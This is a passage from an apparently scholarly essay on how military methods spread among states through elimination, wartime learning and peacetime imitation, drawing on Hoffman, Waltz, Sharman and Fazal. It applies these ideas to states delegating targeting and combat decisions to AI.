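| 0 | 26.7% | 20% | 6.7 |
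| 0.5 | 28.6% | 26.7% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 |

Ruler 2 loses two wars in three, but the ruler's successor fights better in every row and catches up entirely when f is 1. All of the improvement comes from survivors changing.

Hoffman concludes that a military technology advances fastest when rulers fight often, spend heavily, focus that spending on the new technology, and can easily adopt one another's innovations. A ruler who also has to pay for mounted archers makes fewer attempts at improving guns. Distance makes copying harder, as does the need to move whole teams of skilled people, since much of the knowledge came from practice rather than books. In Europe, distances were short and markets for military goods were well developed, so rulers faced few obstacles to copying. Progress slows as a technology approaches its limit, unless new knowledge keeps raising that limit.

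The model shows that military progress doesn't require elimination, but it can't show that elimination was unimportant, because no state in it can be eliminated. Hoffman does say that adding a penalty for defeat leaves the results essentially the same. The model also skips the hardest parts of the cycle by assuming that rulers always recognise the best innovation and that their own side always adopts it.

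Learning in the model is also much slower than the learning Farrell and Hunzeker describe. A round lasts a ruler's reign, and the improvement helps in the next one. This slow pace helps reconcile the model with Murray, who describes adaptation in European wars before the mid-nineteenth century as glacial. It also means that only the discoveries clearly count as learning within wars, because a successor who copies a former enemy's guns after the peace is imitating in peacetime.

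The history Hoffman set out to explain includes much conquest. Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% by 1914, counting Europe itself and former colonies. European rivals improved their weapons by fighting one another, and Cortés and Pizarro used those weapons against the Aztecs and the Incas, who had taken no part in the tournament. Learning among near equals can thus help them eliminate outsiders, and f strongly affects whether a state learns or is eliminated. If military software is as hard to observe as Scharre suggests, f could be low for AI, which would leave larger gaps between rivals and more room for conquest.

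### What learning implies for delegation to AI

If delegation spreads through learning, states should delegate in response to problems that people fighting a war can identify. If jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, terminal guidance can complete the attack while leaving the choice of target with the pilot. An army with too few soldiers has a reason to let one operator supervise several weapons, which means less human attention for each strike. When missiles arrive faster than a crew can react, an automatic mode like that of the Phalanx is the obvious remedy. Each problem leads states to delegate a different decision, so a state might delegate one kind almost completely and others hardly at all.

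Delegation is also only one possible remedy. A drone unit that loses its radio links could change frequencies or control its drones by cable, and a government short of soldiers could conscript more. Hunzeker warns that an apparently revolutionary weapon may barely change the best way to fight, as seems to have been true of tanks in the First World War. A technology's value also depends on how forces are organised to use it. Early in the Second World War, German radar was more advanced than British radar, but Britain had built its radar into a whole system of air defence. Murray writes that Germany did the same only after the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943. An army could likewise have capable targeting software for years and reorganise around it only after a disaster. It could also stop delegating if the enemy learned to fool the software, or if the original problem went away.

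The cycle works best on decisions whose results come back quickly and often. Software that steers drones into vehicles gets a result from every flight, so misses soon reveal a bad version. Software that advises a government on whether to escalate might get one real test in an entire war, and nobody would learn what would have happened under the other choice. Wartime learning could therefore explain why armies let machines handle the last seconds of an attack, but it would be a poor explanation if governments came to rely on machines for strategy.

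## The case for peacetime imitation

States can copy one another in peacetime, which is most of the time. Among the ten invented states from earlier, learning within wars raised average delegation by at most 4.8 percentage points in a decade, because only one laggard in five went to war. If all eight laggards copied the leaders in peacetime and raised their delegation to 40%, the average would rise by 24 points.

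The case for peacetime imitation rests on the assumption that every lagging state wants to copy the leaders. Some scholars think states copy because they fear losing, and others think they copy because respectable states are expected to have a certain kind of army. In practice the two motives can be hard to tell apart.

### Copying from fear

Waltz gave imitation a large role alongside elimination. In *Theory of International Politics*, he argued that other states shape a state's behaviour through both competition and socialisation. Through socialisation, newcomers and rebels come to act like everyone else because standing apart puts them at too great a disadvantage. His example was Russia's Bolshevik government, which took power in 1917 with contempt for ordinary diplomacy. By 1922 it needed other states' help, and its envoys were negotiating at the Genoa conference much as other envoys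 did.

In Waltz's account, states imitate the militaries that win wars. Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the main continental powers and Japan soon copied its general staff, the body of trained officers that plans wars in advance. Britain and the United States did not, because, Waltz argued, they were outside the immediate competition. That may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any state that fails to copy, so testing it requires a separate measure of how threatened each state was.

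This kind of copying requires more of governments than elimination does. Mearsheimer quotes Waltz telling a 2008 conference, "I don't like the word rationality. I'll admit it." A frightened government has to see a danger and choose a model to follow, even if it isn't fully rational.

Fear can push states to copy their rivals even if no state is eliminated. Under the invented odds used earlier, copying would cut a lagging state's chance of defeat in a decade from 12% to 8%, and its chance of being absorbed from 1.2% to 0.8%. The first reduction is ten times the second, so a government that fears any defeat has a much stronger reason to copy than one that fears only being absorbed.

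### Prussian methods in South America

Resende-Santos (2007) built a theory of military imitation on Waltz's ideas in *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army*, and examined it in Argentina, Brazil and Chile, which all tried to adopt German methods in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Andrew Kirkendall agrees that Prussia's defeat of the much admired French army prompted their interest in these methods, and credits the book with showing how far each country acted out of fear of the other two. Chile's success in the War of the Pacific (1879–1884) made the fear worse, because taking land from Bolivia and Peru increased its neighbours' hostility. Chile expected to fight Argentina next, so it took the lead in reform before the war ended.

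Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* follows the changes in Chile's weapons, conscription, officer training and general staff. Another chapter, *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, notes that South American governments hired German and French missions to direct their reforms, so the methods almost certainly came from those countries. Germany and France had themselves copied some of their methods. Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon after he defeated it at Jena and Auerstedt, and France borrowed from Prussia after 1870.

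Fear explains who wanted reform better than when it happened. Argentina's war minister warned in 1896 that countries could no longer improvise armies. Yet, according to *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, Argentina had relied on its old army for a decade after Chile began reforming its own, and money wasn't the obstacle, since Argentina was one of the richest countries in the world. Brazil was even slower to reform. Its first two presidents after 1889 were soldiers who knew how inadequate its forces were, but civilians distrusted the military, and state governments were strong enough to block compulsory service.

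Chile and Argentina settled their main disputes in 1902 and never fought the war they had prepared for. What they feared was closer to losing territory than to elimination. Bolivia had lost its coast and Peru its far south, but both states had survived.

The Chilean case is also less peaceful than it looks, because a war helped decide whose methods Chile adopted, though it was a civil war. Emil Körner, a German officer hired as an adviser, arrived in 1885. Ibarrola Zamora argues in *Las reformas de las fuerzas chilenas de tierra* that the government's reform plans of the late 1880s did not follow the Prussian model and discarded Körner's first measures. When the civil war broke out in 1891, Körner joined the rebels, and their victory gave him the authority to remake the army.

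Historians also disagree about how much Chile really adopted from Germany. In *The Grand Illusion*, Sater and Herwig argue that Chile's army looked Prussian but was ill-fed, poorly equipped, corrupt and demoralized. The publisher's description of the book attributes the failure to German institutions and policies that didn't suit Chile. Fear could still have been the motive, since a frightened government can copy badly. But their account gives reason not to measure imitation by what an army buys or wears. An army could install targeting software in headquarters that lack good data for it, and officers would go on choosing targets as before.

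### Copying for standing

If states copy other militaries to gain standing, one would expect their armies to look better than they fight. Eyre (1997), in *The very model of the major modern military*, studied the spread of weapons between 1960 and 1990 and compared acquiring a modern army to acquiring a flag, since both are partly ways of showing that a country is a sovereign state. On this view, a government might want supersonic fighters even if it has no enemy to use them against. Eyre found that countries more involved in world culture asserted their sovereignty more visibly through their armed forces. Eyre and Mark Suchman had earlier applied the same approach to conventional weapons in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, edited by Katzenstein (1996).

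Theo Farrell, whose study of British brigades in Helmand supports the case for learning within wars, also argues in *World Culture and Military Power* (2005) that shared ideas about what a proper army looks like lead states in very different situations to build similar ones. Ireland, which he had studied earlier, is an example. The Irish had won their independence largely through guerrilla war, but the new state built a small regular army, modelled on Britain's, that would have had little hope of stopping a British invasion.

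Eyre's finding could have other explanations. Countries with more outside contacts may also have more allies, easier credit and more arms salesmen visiting their defence ministries, and during the Cold War the superpowers supplied many weapons for their own reasons. A better test would compare purchases of showy weapons with purchases of equally useful plain ones. A government that fears attack has reason to buy both, while one that wants prestige should favour the showy ones.

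International standing might even help a weak state survive. The sociologist David Strang found that European empires mostly colonised polities they had not recognised as sovereign and seldom took over those they had recognised. If recognition protects a state, looking like a proper state could help it more than having an army that fights well.

Fear should lead states with dangerous neighbours to delegate to AI the decisions they think win wars. States seeking prestige have more reason to parade drones, publish an AI strategy or set up a new command, all of which they can do while people still make every decision. Outsiders can't easily compare software, as Scharre points out, and a targeting algorithm that nobody can see brings little prestige.

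### Sharman's argument

J. C. Sharman's *War, selection, and micro-states* (European Journal of International Relations, 2015) uses the sociological view to challenge both the elimination and learning arguments. Both draw heavily on economics, where competition is supposed to make organisations efficient either by eliminating inefficient ones or by leading them to learn.

Sharman objects that states die too rarely for elimination to have this effect. Also, if war eliminated states with poor armies, the weakest states should be disappearing first, but they are surviving.

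Sharman argues that learning depends on five conditions. An organisation needs frequent feedback to compare methods, and its environment must change slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful. The causes of success and failure must be clear, or the organisation will credit the wrong method. Its members need strong incentives to find the right answer, and reform must be easy enough to carry out once they find it.

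States seldom meet these conditions. A great power may go decades between major wars, and by the next one its weapons and opponents have changed. Any victory has many possible causes. Officers can have long careers without anyone finding out whether their ideas work, and ministries can block a reform that everyone agrees is needed.

Economists can make generous assumptions about how firms learn, because firms that don't learn go out of business. Sharman argues that such assumptions are justified only where elimination is strong. If bad learners also survive, survival is not evidence of learning, and researchers have to show the learning directly.

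This also weakens part of the case for copying from fear. Governments in South America were drawing a lesson from somebody else's war, and it was hard to know whether Prussia had won because of its general staff, its conscripts, its railways or French mistakes. Fear can still make armies alike, but this removes the reason to think that what they copy is any good. Rivalry could therefore spread delegation to AI widely even if it helped no one.

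### Three very small states

Sharman's evidence comes from three micro-states: the Seychelles, St Kitts and Nevis, and Nauru. If military weakness led to the elimination of states, these three should not have survived.

The Seychelles, an Indian Ocean island country, became independent in 1976. A year later, a few dozen armed men overthrew the president. In 1981, foreign mercenaries flew in disguised as a beer-drinking club, but their coup failed after a customs officer found a gun in their luggage. Soldiers in the country's army mutinied in 1982, and Tanzanian troops helped put them down. Despite this instability, no other state annexed the country. Its army seems to have endangered the government as much as it protected it. Kirkendall similarly remarks that the South American reforms eventually weakened civilian control of the military.

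St Kitts and Nevis, in the Caribbean, disbanded its small defence force in 1981, became independent in 1983 and had no army until 1997. The most serious recent threat to its territory was a 1998 referendum in which 62% of voters in Nevis chose to leave the federation, a little short of the two thirds needed.

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres with about 10,000 people, has no armed forces and relies on Australia for its defence. It used up most of its wealth from phosphate mining and came close to bankruptcy, which would have put many firms out of business. Nauru remained sovereign and even profited from its sovereignty, for example by switching diplomatic recognition between Taiwan and China in return for aid.

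These histories fit what *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016), a later article by Sharman, calls a permissive international system, in which states can multiply and survive. They are good evidence against the idea that every state must fight efficiently to survive, but weaker evidence that states build armies for status, because St Kitts and Nevis went fourteen years without an army as a recognised state, and Nauru still has none.

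### An army in its third year of war

Sharman's case against learning is strongest when the only lessons come from rare wars between great powers. Applying the five conditions to an army that has already been fighting for two years gives different results.

Armies now get frequent feedback, at least on small decisions. Suppose one way of steering a drone hits 40% of the time and another hits 60%. By the usual statistical standards, an army would need roughly 95 attempts with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At ten attempts a day with each, that takes less than ten days, and crews that film their strikes, as many in Ukraine do, can check the results. A state that learned only from who won its wars, and fought one every 25 years, would need more than 2,000 years to try even one method 95 times. Some decisions, such as whether to escalate, are still too rare to provide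 frequent feedback.

Conditions change faster in war than in peace, because the enemy works to make each lesson useless. If the better method hits only 50% of the time, the army needs about 385 attempts with each method, or more than five weeks at the same pace. An enemy that changes its jamming every month would make the answer obsolete before the army found it. The army can therefore detect large differences between methods but may never detect small ones. Some problems last longer, such as a shortage of soldiers or a long front, and lessons about those stay useful for longer.

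Causes also remain unclear. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the two methods face similar targets, which is rarely true in battle. An army could assign the software at random and compare the results, but commanders under attack may well refuse to leave half their crews with what they think is the worse version. An army can more easily learn whether software kept a drone on target after the radio link failed than whether letting machines choose targets helped win a battle.

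Anyone whose life or country is at stake has much stronger incentives than in peacetime. Posen's view of threatened states supports this. But the kind of war matters. A government fighting far from home can lose without being in danger itself, and a general may still defend a failed plan to protect their reputation.

War frees up money for reform and breaks political deadlocks, but an army can't easily pull brigades out of the line to retrain them. Russia's experience shows how hard a large army can be to reform. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, writes that reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003 failed to transform the Russian forces, although they fought two wars in Chechnya in those years. The reform that succeeded began in 2008. RealClearWorld's *Emulation and Military Change in Russia* (2020) places its launch after that year's five-day war with Georgia and treats it as a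 case of emulation, which Farrell and Terry Terriff define as importing tools and ways of war by imitating other armed forces. Such a short war gave Russia little feedback, but Russia then had peacetime in which to reorganise.

Software should be easier to change than conscription or the structure of a general staff. A unit can update its drones overnight, and a commander does not need a new law to let machines take over the last seconds of an attack.

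Elimination is also stronger among the units of an army at war than among states. This partly meets Sharman's demand that generous assumptions about learning rest on strong elimination, but only if the units that fight badly fare worse. Commanders often send their best brigades to the most dangerous places, so those brigades may be destroyed first.

### What micro-states reveal about great powers

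Waltz thought that a theory of international politics had to start from the great powers, since they set the conditions for everyone else. He wrote that basing one on Malaysia and Costa Rica would be as ridiculous as basing a theory of oligopoly on an industry's minor firms. In *Sovereignty at the Extremes*, by contrast, Sharman argues that if the lack of any authority above states is dangerous, the danger should be most visible in the smallest and weakest states and least visible in great powers, which can look after themselves.

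Sharman has the stronger argument about elimination. If military competition eliminates weak states, it should eliminate some of the weakest, yet micro-states survive. Their survival may depend, however, on stronger states' ability to fight. Nauru can do without an army partly because Australia has one, and few governments would gain much by conquering Nauru anyway. The United States and China have no such protector, and each has a rival that would benefit from its decline. As Rendall pointed out, great powers can also lose influence without being eliminated, and micro-states have very little influence to lose.

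States of middling strength are more informative, particularly those that are worth attacking, can't count on winning and have no reliable protector. Chile and Argentina were roughly in that position in the 1890s. Both copied, but Argentina took ten years to start even though it had a hostile neighbour and plenty of money.

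## Do militarily weak states die?

Argentina fell about ten years behind Chile and survived. If military methods spread through elimination, cases like this have to be unusual. States must die fairly often, and those with outdated methods must die first. Political scientists had long assumed that states want above all to survive, but nobody systematically studied how often they die until Tanisha Fazal in the early 2000s.

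### How often states have died

Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, defined state death as a loss of control over foreign policy. She used event history analysis, a statistical method also used to study how long medical patients live. For each year since 1816, it compares the states that died with those that survived, and estimates how a state's characteristics affected its risk. She expected the risk to be highest for buffer states, which lie between two rivals. She also accounted for each state's power and alliances, and for changes in world politics after 1945.

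Buffer states were significantly more likely to die than other states. Violent state deaths (conquests and occupations) almost ceased after 1945. Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, which is the result that fits the elimination argument least well.

Sharman used Fazal's data to argue that states are rarely eliminated. By Sharman's reading, other states conquered 50 of 206 states, only 15 of them permanently, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 states die each year. By comparison, more than 1 in 10 US firms close each year.

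A rate that low must leave out the states that came back. Even if all 206 had existed for the whole period of about 190 years, 50 deaths in some 39,000 years of statehood would be more than 1 in 1,000. The figure of 15 also looks too small. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, writes that about half the states that died violently since 1816 later came back, which would leave about 25 permanent deaths out of 50. With that correction alone, the rate would still be below 2 in 1,000.

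The choice of years matters more. Fazal writes that a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. That makes about 43 deaths among some 65 states at a time, or roughly 5 deaths per 1,000 states a year. Unlike Sharman's figure, this rate includes temporary and peaceful deaths and excludes the safer decades since 1945.

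Temporary deaths should probably count, because a state that comes back may fight differently. Fazal classes the US occupation of Iraq in 2003 as a violent death. The occupiers dissolved the Iraqi army and built a new one along American lines, which changed how Iraq fought even though it later regained control of its foreign policy. Kuwait's seven months under Iraqi rule are a weaker example, since its rulers returned and rebuilt much of what they had before.

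Sharman's comparison with firms still holds after the correction. At 5 deaths in 1,000 a year, a group of states would take nearly 140 years to lose half its members, while a group of firms closing at a rate of 1 in 10 a year would take less than seven. If the ten invented states from earlier died at the same overall rate of 5 in 1,000 a year, and laggards died twice as often as heavy delegators, elimination would raise average delegation by only about 0.2 percentage points in a decade.

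### Who counts as a state

These rates depend on which polities are counted as states. The standard list comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on states and conflicts. For the years before 1920, it includes only countries with at least 500,000 people that both Britain and France recognised diplomatically, according to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*. For 1820, it has only 23 states, all in Europe and the Americas, according to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, a review of a book by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths. If Britain conquered an Indian kingdom without ever exchanging diplomats with it, the kingdom was never on the list, so its conquest isn't counted as a state death.

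Fazal saw the problem and widened the list for her 2007 book. In *State Membership in the International System*, she explains that she also counted polities that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France, provided they had enough people. Butcher and Griffiths went much further, according to Our World in Data, requiring only 10,000 people, internal control over much of the territory, control of foreign relations and recognition by a state's own peers.

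Those rules apply to the second version of their list. The first version, in Griffiths and Butcher's *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011* (2013), had 363 states. In that version, the number existing at one time fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century and reached its lowest point in 1912. The second version, in Butcher and Griffiths's *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020), has 482 states, and their later book gives the number existing in 1820 as about 219. Fewer than 200 states exist today, so close to 290 of the 482 have disappeared. If about 130 existed at a time on average, which is a guess, around 11 in 1,000 disappeared each year.

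| Whose count | What it covers | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sharman, from Fazal's data | Permanent conquests since 1816 | Under 1 |
| Fazal | All state deaths, 1816–1945 | About 5 |
| Butcher and Griffiths | All disappearances, 1816–2016 | About 11 |
| Sharman, for comparison | Closures of US firms | Over 100 |

The first and last rates are Sharman's. The middle two are rough calculations from the published totals and include states that ended peacefully. Griffiths and Butcher attribute the nineteenth-century decline to conquest, unification and states joining others. In South and Southeast Asia the number of states fell steadily, while in Africa new states kept forming as others died.

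Colonial conquest was nonetheless a large part of the decline. David Strang counted 263 unrecognised polities that became colonies or protectorates, more than five times the 50 conquests in Sharman's count. Any assessment of whether military competition destroys states has to include them. With them included, elimination looks like a danger for much of the nineteenth-century world, though still much slower than bankruptcy.

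### Whether outdated armies were to blame

A high death rate supports the elimination argument only if outdated methods caused the deaths. Fazal's result on power is only indirect evidence of this, because the usual index of national power combines population, industry, troops and military spending. A huge country with an old-fashioned army scores well on it, as China did before Japan beat it in 1895, and a small country with an excellent army scores badly. Power measured this way could therefore be weakly related to survival even if military methods mattered a great deal.

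Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, extended the search to what he calls territorial contenders, which control land and people without diplomatic recognition, as Somaliland does today. He too found that strength was unrelated to death, and that states that won conflicts didn't last longer. Gleditsch, in a review, reports that defeat did raise the risk of death. The two findings are compatible if winning a war leaves a state no safer than staying out of one. In some of the deaths Lemke counts, a contender replaced a government, which would count here as a change of regime in a surviving state.

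The colonial cases are a better place to look for the effect of outdated methods. Hoffman treats gunpowder technology as a main cause of European conquest. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), Sharman disputes this for the period before the Industrial Revolution. He argues that the innovations supposed to have transformed war in Europe were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. Europeans expanded by winning local support and, above all, by deferring to powerful rulers they couldn't defeat. Cortés, for instance, besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and many times that number of local allies.

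Most of the state deaths on Butcher and Griffiths' list happened outside the centuries that argument covers. By the late nineteenth century, European armies had machine guns, quick-firing rifles and river gunboats. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian force killed more than 10,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost about 50 of its own. The Sudanese state collapsed, apparently because it had fallen behind militarily.

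Other cases fit less well. The Sikh state in Punjab had infantry trained by European officers and strong artillery, but Britain annexed it in 1849 after two hard wars. Ethiopia bought modern rifles, beat an Italian army in 1896 and kept its independence for another forty years, until Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas. Ethiopia's history supports the idea that modern weapons can save a state, and shows that a laggard may be able to buy them.

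Strang's *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion* (1991) offers a different explanation, that Europeans treated recognised sovereigns as members of a community and almost everyone else as available for conquest. Fazal similarly found that African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with the imperial powers were more likely to die than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted those powers' consulates and embassies. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab but never set up diplomatic missions there, and it took over all three.

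Diplomatic recognition may partly reflect strength, because European governments had more reason to send ambassadors to rulers they couldn't easily overthrow. But several Latin American republics survived even though they would have been easier to beat than Punjab. Falling behind militarily probably explains many colonial conquests, especially late ones, but it doesn't explain why empires attacked some weak polities and left others alone.

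### Small states in early modern Europe

The strongest numerical evidence for elimination seems to come from Europe. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 polities in the sixteenth century and about 25 when he wrote in 1975. That is a net loss of 6 or 7 per 1,000 a year, close to the rate in Fazal's data. The estimate is rough, and the decline includes polities that ended through royal marriages and inheritance.

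Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, used new data on all European states between 1100 and 1790 to test the explanation behind the count, that changes in warfare favoured large states. If they had, small states should have become rarer and died sooner. He found that the typical state stayed small throughout and that, between 1500 and 1790, small states were more likely to survive than large ones. He argues that political authority stayed fragmented where towns grew rich, because local rulers there had the resources to stay independent.

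If Abramson is right, much of the decline in Tilly's count came after 1790. Napoleon's victories led to the merger of hundreds of small German territories within a few years, and Italy and Germany unified later in the nineteenth century. War played a large part in both changes, but most of those German territories were too small to resist France, whatever methods they used.

Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues replied in 2023 that Abramson had studied the size and survival of states without directly testing whether war made them grow. They matched maps of European borders with data on wars from 1490 to 1790. According to Schultz's *Holding the World Together?* (2025), a central result was that states that grew through war tended to grow further, because new territory gave them the power to gain more.

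These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Abramson counted states and Cederman's team tracked territory. Suppose twenty small states hold five units of land each, and one of them conquers nine others. Eleven states are left, ten of them as small as before, so the typical state is the same size. But the conqueror's military methods now cover half the land, up from a twentieth.

Abramson's survival result is harder to fit into this picture, since the conquered states in the example were all small. Early modern conquerors may have mostly taken provinces from states that survived. War would then have spread the winners' methods over more land while eliminating few states, much as in Rendall's version of the theory, in which states gain and lose influence but few die.

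### The partitions of Poland

Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves in 1772, 1793 and 1795, and it disappeared from the map for over a century. Fazal gives Poland as an example of a buffer state, but it had also fallen behind militarily. It had more than twice as many people as Prussia in 1772, but for most of the century its army had fewer than 20,000 men, while Prussia's had more than 150,000. A single member of the Polish parliament could block a new tax.

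In Fazal's theory, a buffer state is in danger even when neither neighbour particularly wants to conquer it. Each fears that the other will take it and become stronger, and neither can make a believable promise to leave it alone. Suppose an intact buffer is worth 10 to a neighbour, seizing it first is worth 6 after the costs of war, and letting the rival have it is worth nothing. If p is the chance that the rival will seize it, the neighbour does better by attacking when:

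6 > 10 × (1 − p), or p > 0.4

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how lag and location can combine. If a good army makes the buffer harder to conquer, so that seizing it is worth only 3, attacking makes sense only when p is above 0.7. A capable army can't change a state's location, but it can make its neighbours less likely to attack out of fear.

A state in a dangerous position can survive, as Prussia did in the Seven Years' War (1756–1763). It faced Austria, France and Russia at once, each with a larger population. Its army was a large part of the reason it survived, but so was luck. Russia changed sides in 1762, when a new tsar who admired Prussia's king came to the throne.

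Poland fell behind partly because its neighbours held it back. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the Polish constitution, including the veto that kept the state poor. The Poles later tried to catch up. Parliament voted in 1788 to raise an army of 100,000, and a new constitution abolished the veto in 1791. Russia responded by invading the next year. Prussia, which had signed an alliance with Poland in 1790, refused to help and then took a share of Polish land. A national rising in 1794 failed, and the last partition followed.

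Poland was therefore both a laggard and a buffer, and its position helped to keep it a laggard. It is probably the clearest European case of every step that elimination requires, since a state with a weak army lost and its conquerors ran the territory their own way. The powers most able to resist each conquest were sharing in it, so the coalition that Waltz's theory would suggest did not form. Poland ceased to exist seven years after it voted for a larger army, whereas Prussia kept enough land and independence after its collapse in 1806 to rebuild.

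### Survival after 1945

South Vietnam, conquered by North Vietnam in 1975, is the main case since 1945 of one state absorbing another by force and keeping it. South Vietnam was not obviously behind militarily, since it had a very large army and American aircraft, tanks and artillery. But it had come to depend on American money and air support, and it lost both. If military weakness caused its defeat, the problem was more in how it supplied and led its forces than in a failure to adopt modern weapons.

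Violent deaths of any kind have been rare since then. Kuwait in 1990, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 bring the total to four. Including Hungary in 1956 and Cambodia in 1978, where invaders installed new governments, would make it six. With roughly 150 states on average, six deaths in eighty years is a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 states a year. A more thorough search would find a few more, but even twelve deaths would leave the rate at about a fifth of its pre-1945 level.

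Fazal's *State Death* (2007) attributes the decline of conquest after 1945 to a norm against taking over other states by force, which the United States promoted and helped to enforce. The United Nations Charter made this norm international law in 1945. Goettlich's *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (2025) finds restraints on conquest among nineteenth-century empires, so 1945 may be less of a change than it appears.

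At about the same time, nuclear weapons made great-power war far more dangerous, and the growth of trade let countries obtain each other's resources without ruling them. Schultz adds that economic and military power came to depend less on land and population. The effects of these changes are hard to separate from the effect of the norm with data that mostly compare the years before and after 1945.

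Lemke examined the norm against conquest in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter of his book. A norm between sovereign states should protect recognised states more than unrecognised ones. Lemke found the opposite in the developing world, where death became less likely after 1945 only for the unrecognised ones, which he calls territorial contenders. He attributes the disagreement with earlier research to his sample, because the usual finding that sovereign states became less likely to die after 1945 doesn't hold once he leaves out the developed world. Gleditsch describes Lemke's result a little more mildly, as a bigger fall in the risk of death for contenders than for states.

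This is a serious problem for the view that the norm protects weak states everywhere. Much of the fall in deaths among recognised states apparently comes from the developed world, where Germany conquered other states before 1945 and American and Soviet troops were stationed across Europe afterwards. The norm may still have an effect, because few developing countries had diplomatic recognition before 1945, so there were few deaths among them that a norm could have reduced.

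Conquest has also changed form. Large conquests have become less common since 1945, while small, targeted seizures of territory have continued, according to Altman's research as described by the Dickey Center (*Dan Altman*, 2026). A state with an outdated army now risks losing an island or a border district more than it risks being destroyed. The risk of such a loss can still frighten a government into reform, but these small losses do little to remove states that fail to modernize from the system.

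The norm against conquest may even make it easier for states to lag behind militarily. Fazal cites Boaz Atzili's argument that fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to protect the country's borders. Such a government has little reason to copy a rival's methods, so the norm weakens the pressure to imitate as well as the threat of elimination.

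The norm against territorial conquest protects borders better than it protects governments, so a militarily weak state can die even if its borders don't change. Fazal points out that if Russia had replaced Ukraine's government with a puppet regime, it would not have broken the norm as such, but Ukraine would still have died as a state.

### Russia's attempt on Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was the first attempt in more than thirty years to conquer an entire recognised country. Fazal calls it an outlier for that reason in a 2025 essay, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025). The norm against conquest failed to deter Russia, even though Vladimir Putin had signed a treaty in 2003 fixing the border between the two countries.

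The norm against conquest had more effect on how other states responded. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Legitimate land grabs* (2025) reports that an overwhelming number of UN members rejected Russia's annexation of Crimea and four other Ukrainian regions. It adds that the outrage has since weakened, and that President Trump's talk of acquiring Greenland and Canada has reduced confidence in US opposition to conquest. Fazal worries that the norm could suffer a "death of a thousand cuts" if Russia keeps what it has taken and other states recognise the gain.

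A general return to conquest is less likely than these events might suggest. Schultz estimates that 80% of neighbouring pairs of states either have never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least twenty years ago. Only 7%, or 24 pairs, have active disputes in which a state has threatened or used force in the past twenty years. If elimination becomes a danger again, the danger will probably be concentrated among states like these.

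Ukraine has lost territory but has survived as a state, and it could not rely on the norm alone to do so. In 1991 a coalition sent armies to free Kuwait. Ukraine's supporters sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they did not send armies to fight a nuclear power. Ukraine's survival therefore depended heavily on how well its own army fought.

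## How well have armed forces learned under fire?

An army that begins a war badly can save its state only if it learns the right lessons and improves before it loses. For those lessons to affect how states fight in the long run, armies must also retain them in peacetime.

The Western Front of the First World War is a good test of how well armies learn under fire. Hunzeker's *Dying to Learn* treats it as the closest thing war offers to a natural laboratory, because the British, French and German armies had broadly similar structures and faced the same conditions. Britain's campaign in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, is a useful contrast because Britain could lose there without endangering itself.

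### Four years on the Western Front

By the end of 1914, attackers had to cross open ground under machine-gun and artillery fire, and defenders had to survive heavy bombardment. Hunzeker compares how fast the three armies developed new assault tactics, closer cooperation between infantry, artillery and other branches, and elastic defence. In elastic defence, a thinly held front line gives way and reserves counterattack from behind it. He told Filipoff that officers in all three armies had known before 1914 that firepower was changing war, but that no army had a plan for learning once the fighting started.

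From mid-1915 the British sent infantry forward in straight lines, one wave after another, behind an artillery bombardment. Hunzeker and Harkness consider this a logical response to the army's reliance on artillery. Commanders could hardly communicate with troops once an attack began, so the infantry had to keep to the artillery's timetable. But some German machine guns always survived the shelling, and a line of men made an easy target. At Loos, in autumn 1915, the British lost 43,000 men and gained almost no ground. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme offensive, they suffered nearly 58,000 casualties.

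Headquarters concluded from the Somme that it had to plan even more meticulously. Some divisions tried more flexible attacks, but headquarters didn't back them until early 1917. That February it created Training Branch, an office for gathering and assessing lessons, and issued a manual that made the platoon, a few dozen soldiers with a mix of weapons, the basic fighting unit. By then, attacking in waves had been standard for about twenty months.

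General Fritz von Below, who commanded the main German army on the Somme, ordered his men to hold the front line to the death if necessary and to retake any ground they lost. British and French guns wrecked the trenches, and a division lasted two weeks on average before another relieved it. Many units moved into scattered shell holes, which enemy gunners found harder to locate, and kept more men back for counterattacks.

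*Horizontal military innovation and lessons reports* (Defence in Depth, 2015), by the historian Robert Foley, explains how these ideas spread. In January 1916 the German high command forbade units to exchange reports on the lessons of battle without its approval. The ban collapsed on the Somme, where ninety-six divisions fought, about three-quarters of the German army in the west. Exhausted divisions then went to quiet sectors, where their new neighbours wanted to know what to expect. Foley calls this horizontal innovation, because units taught one another without waiting for the high command. The high command endorsed the new methods in September 1916.

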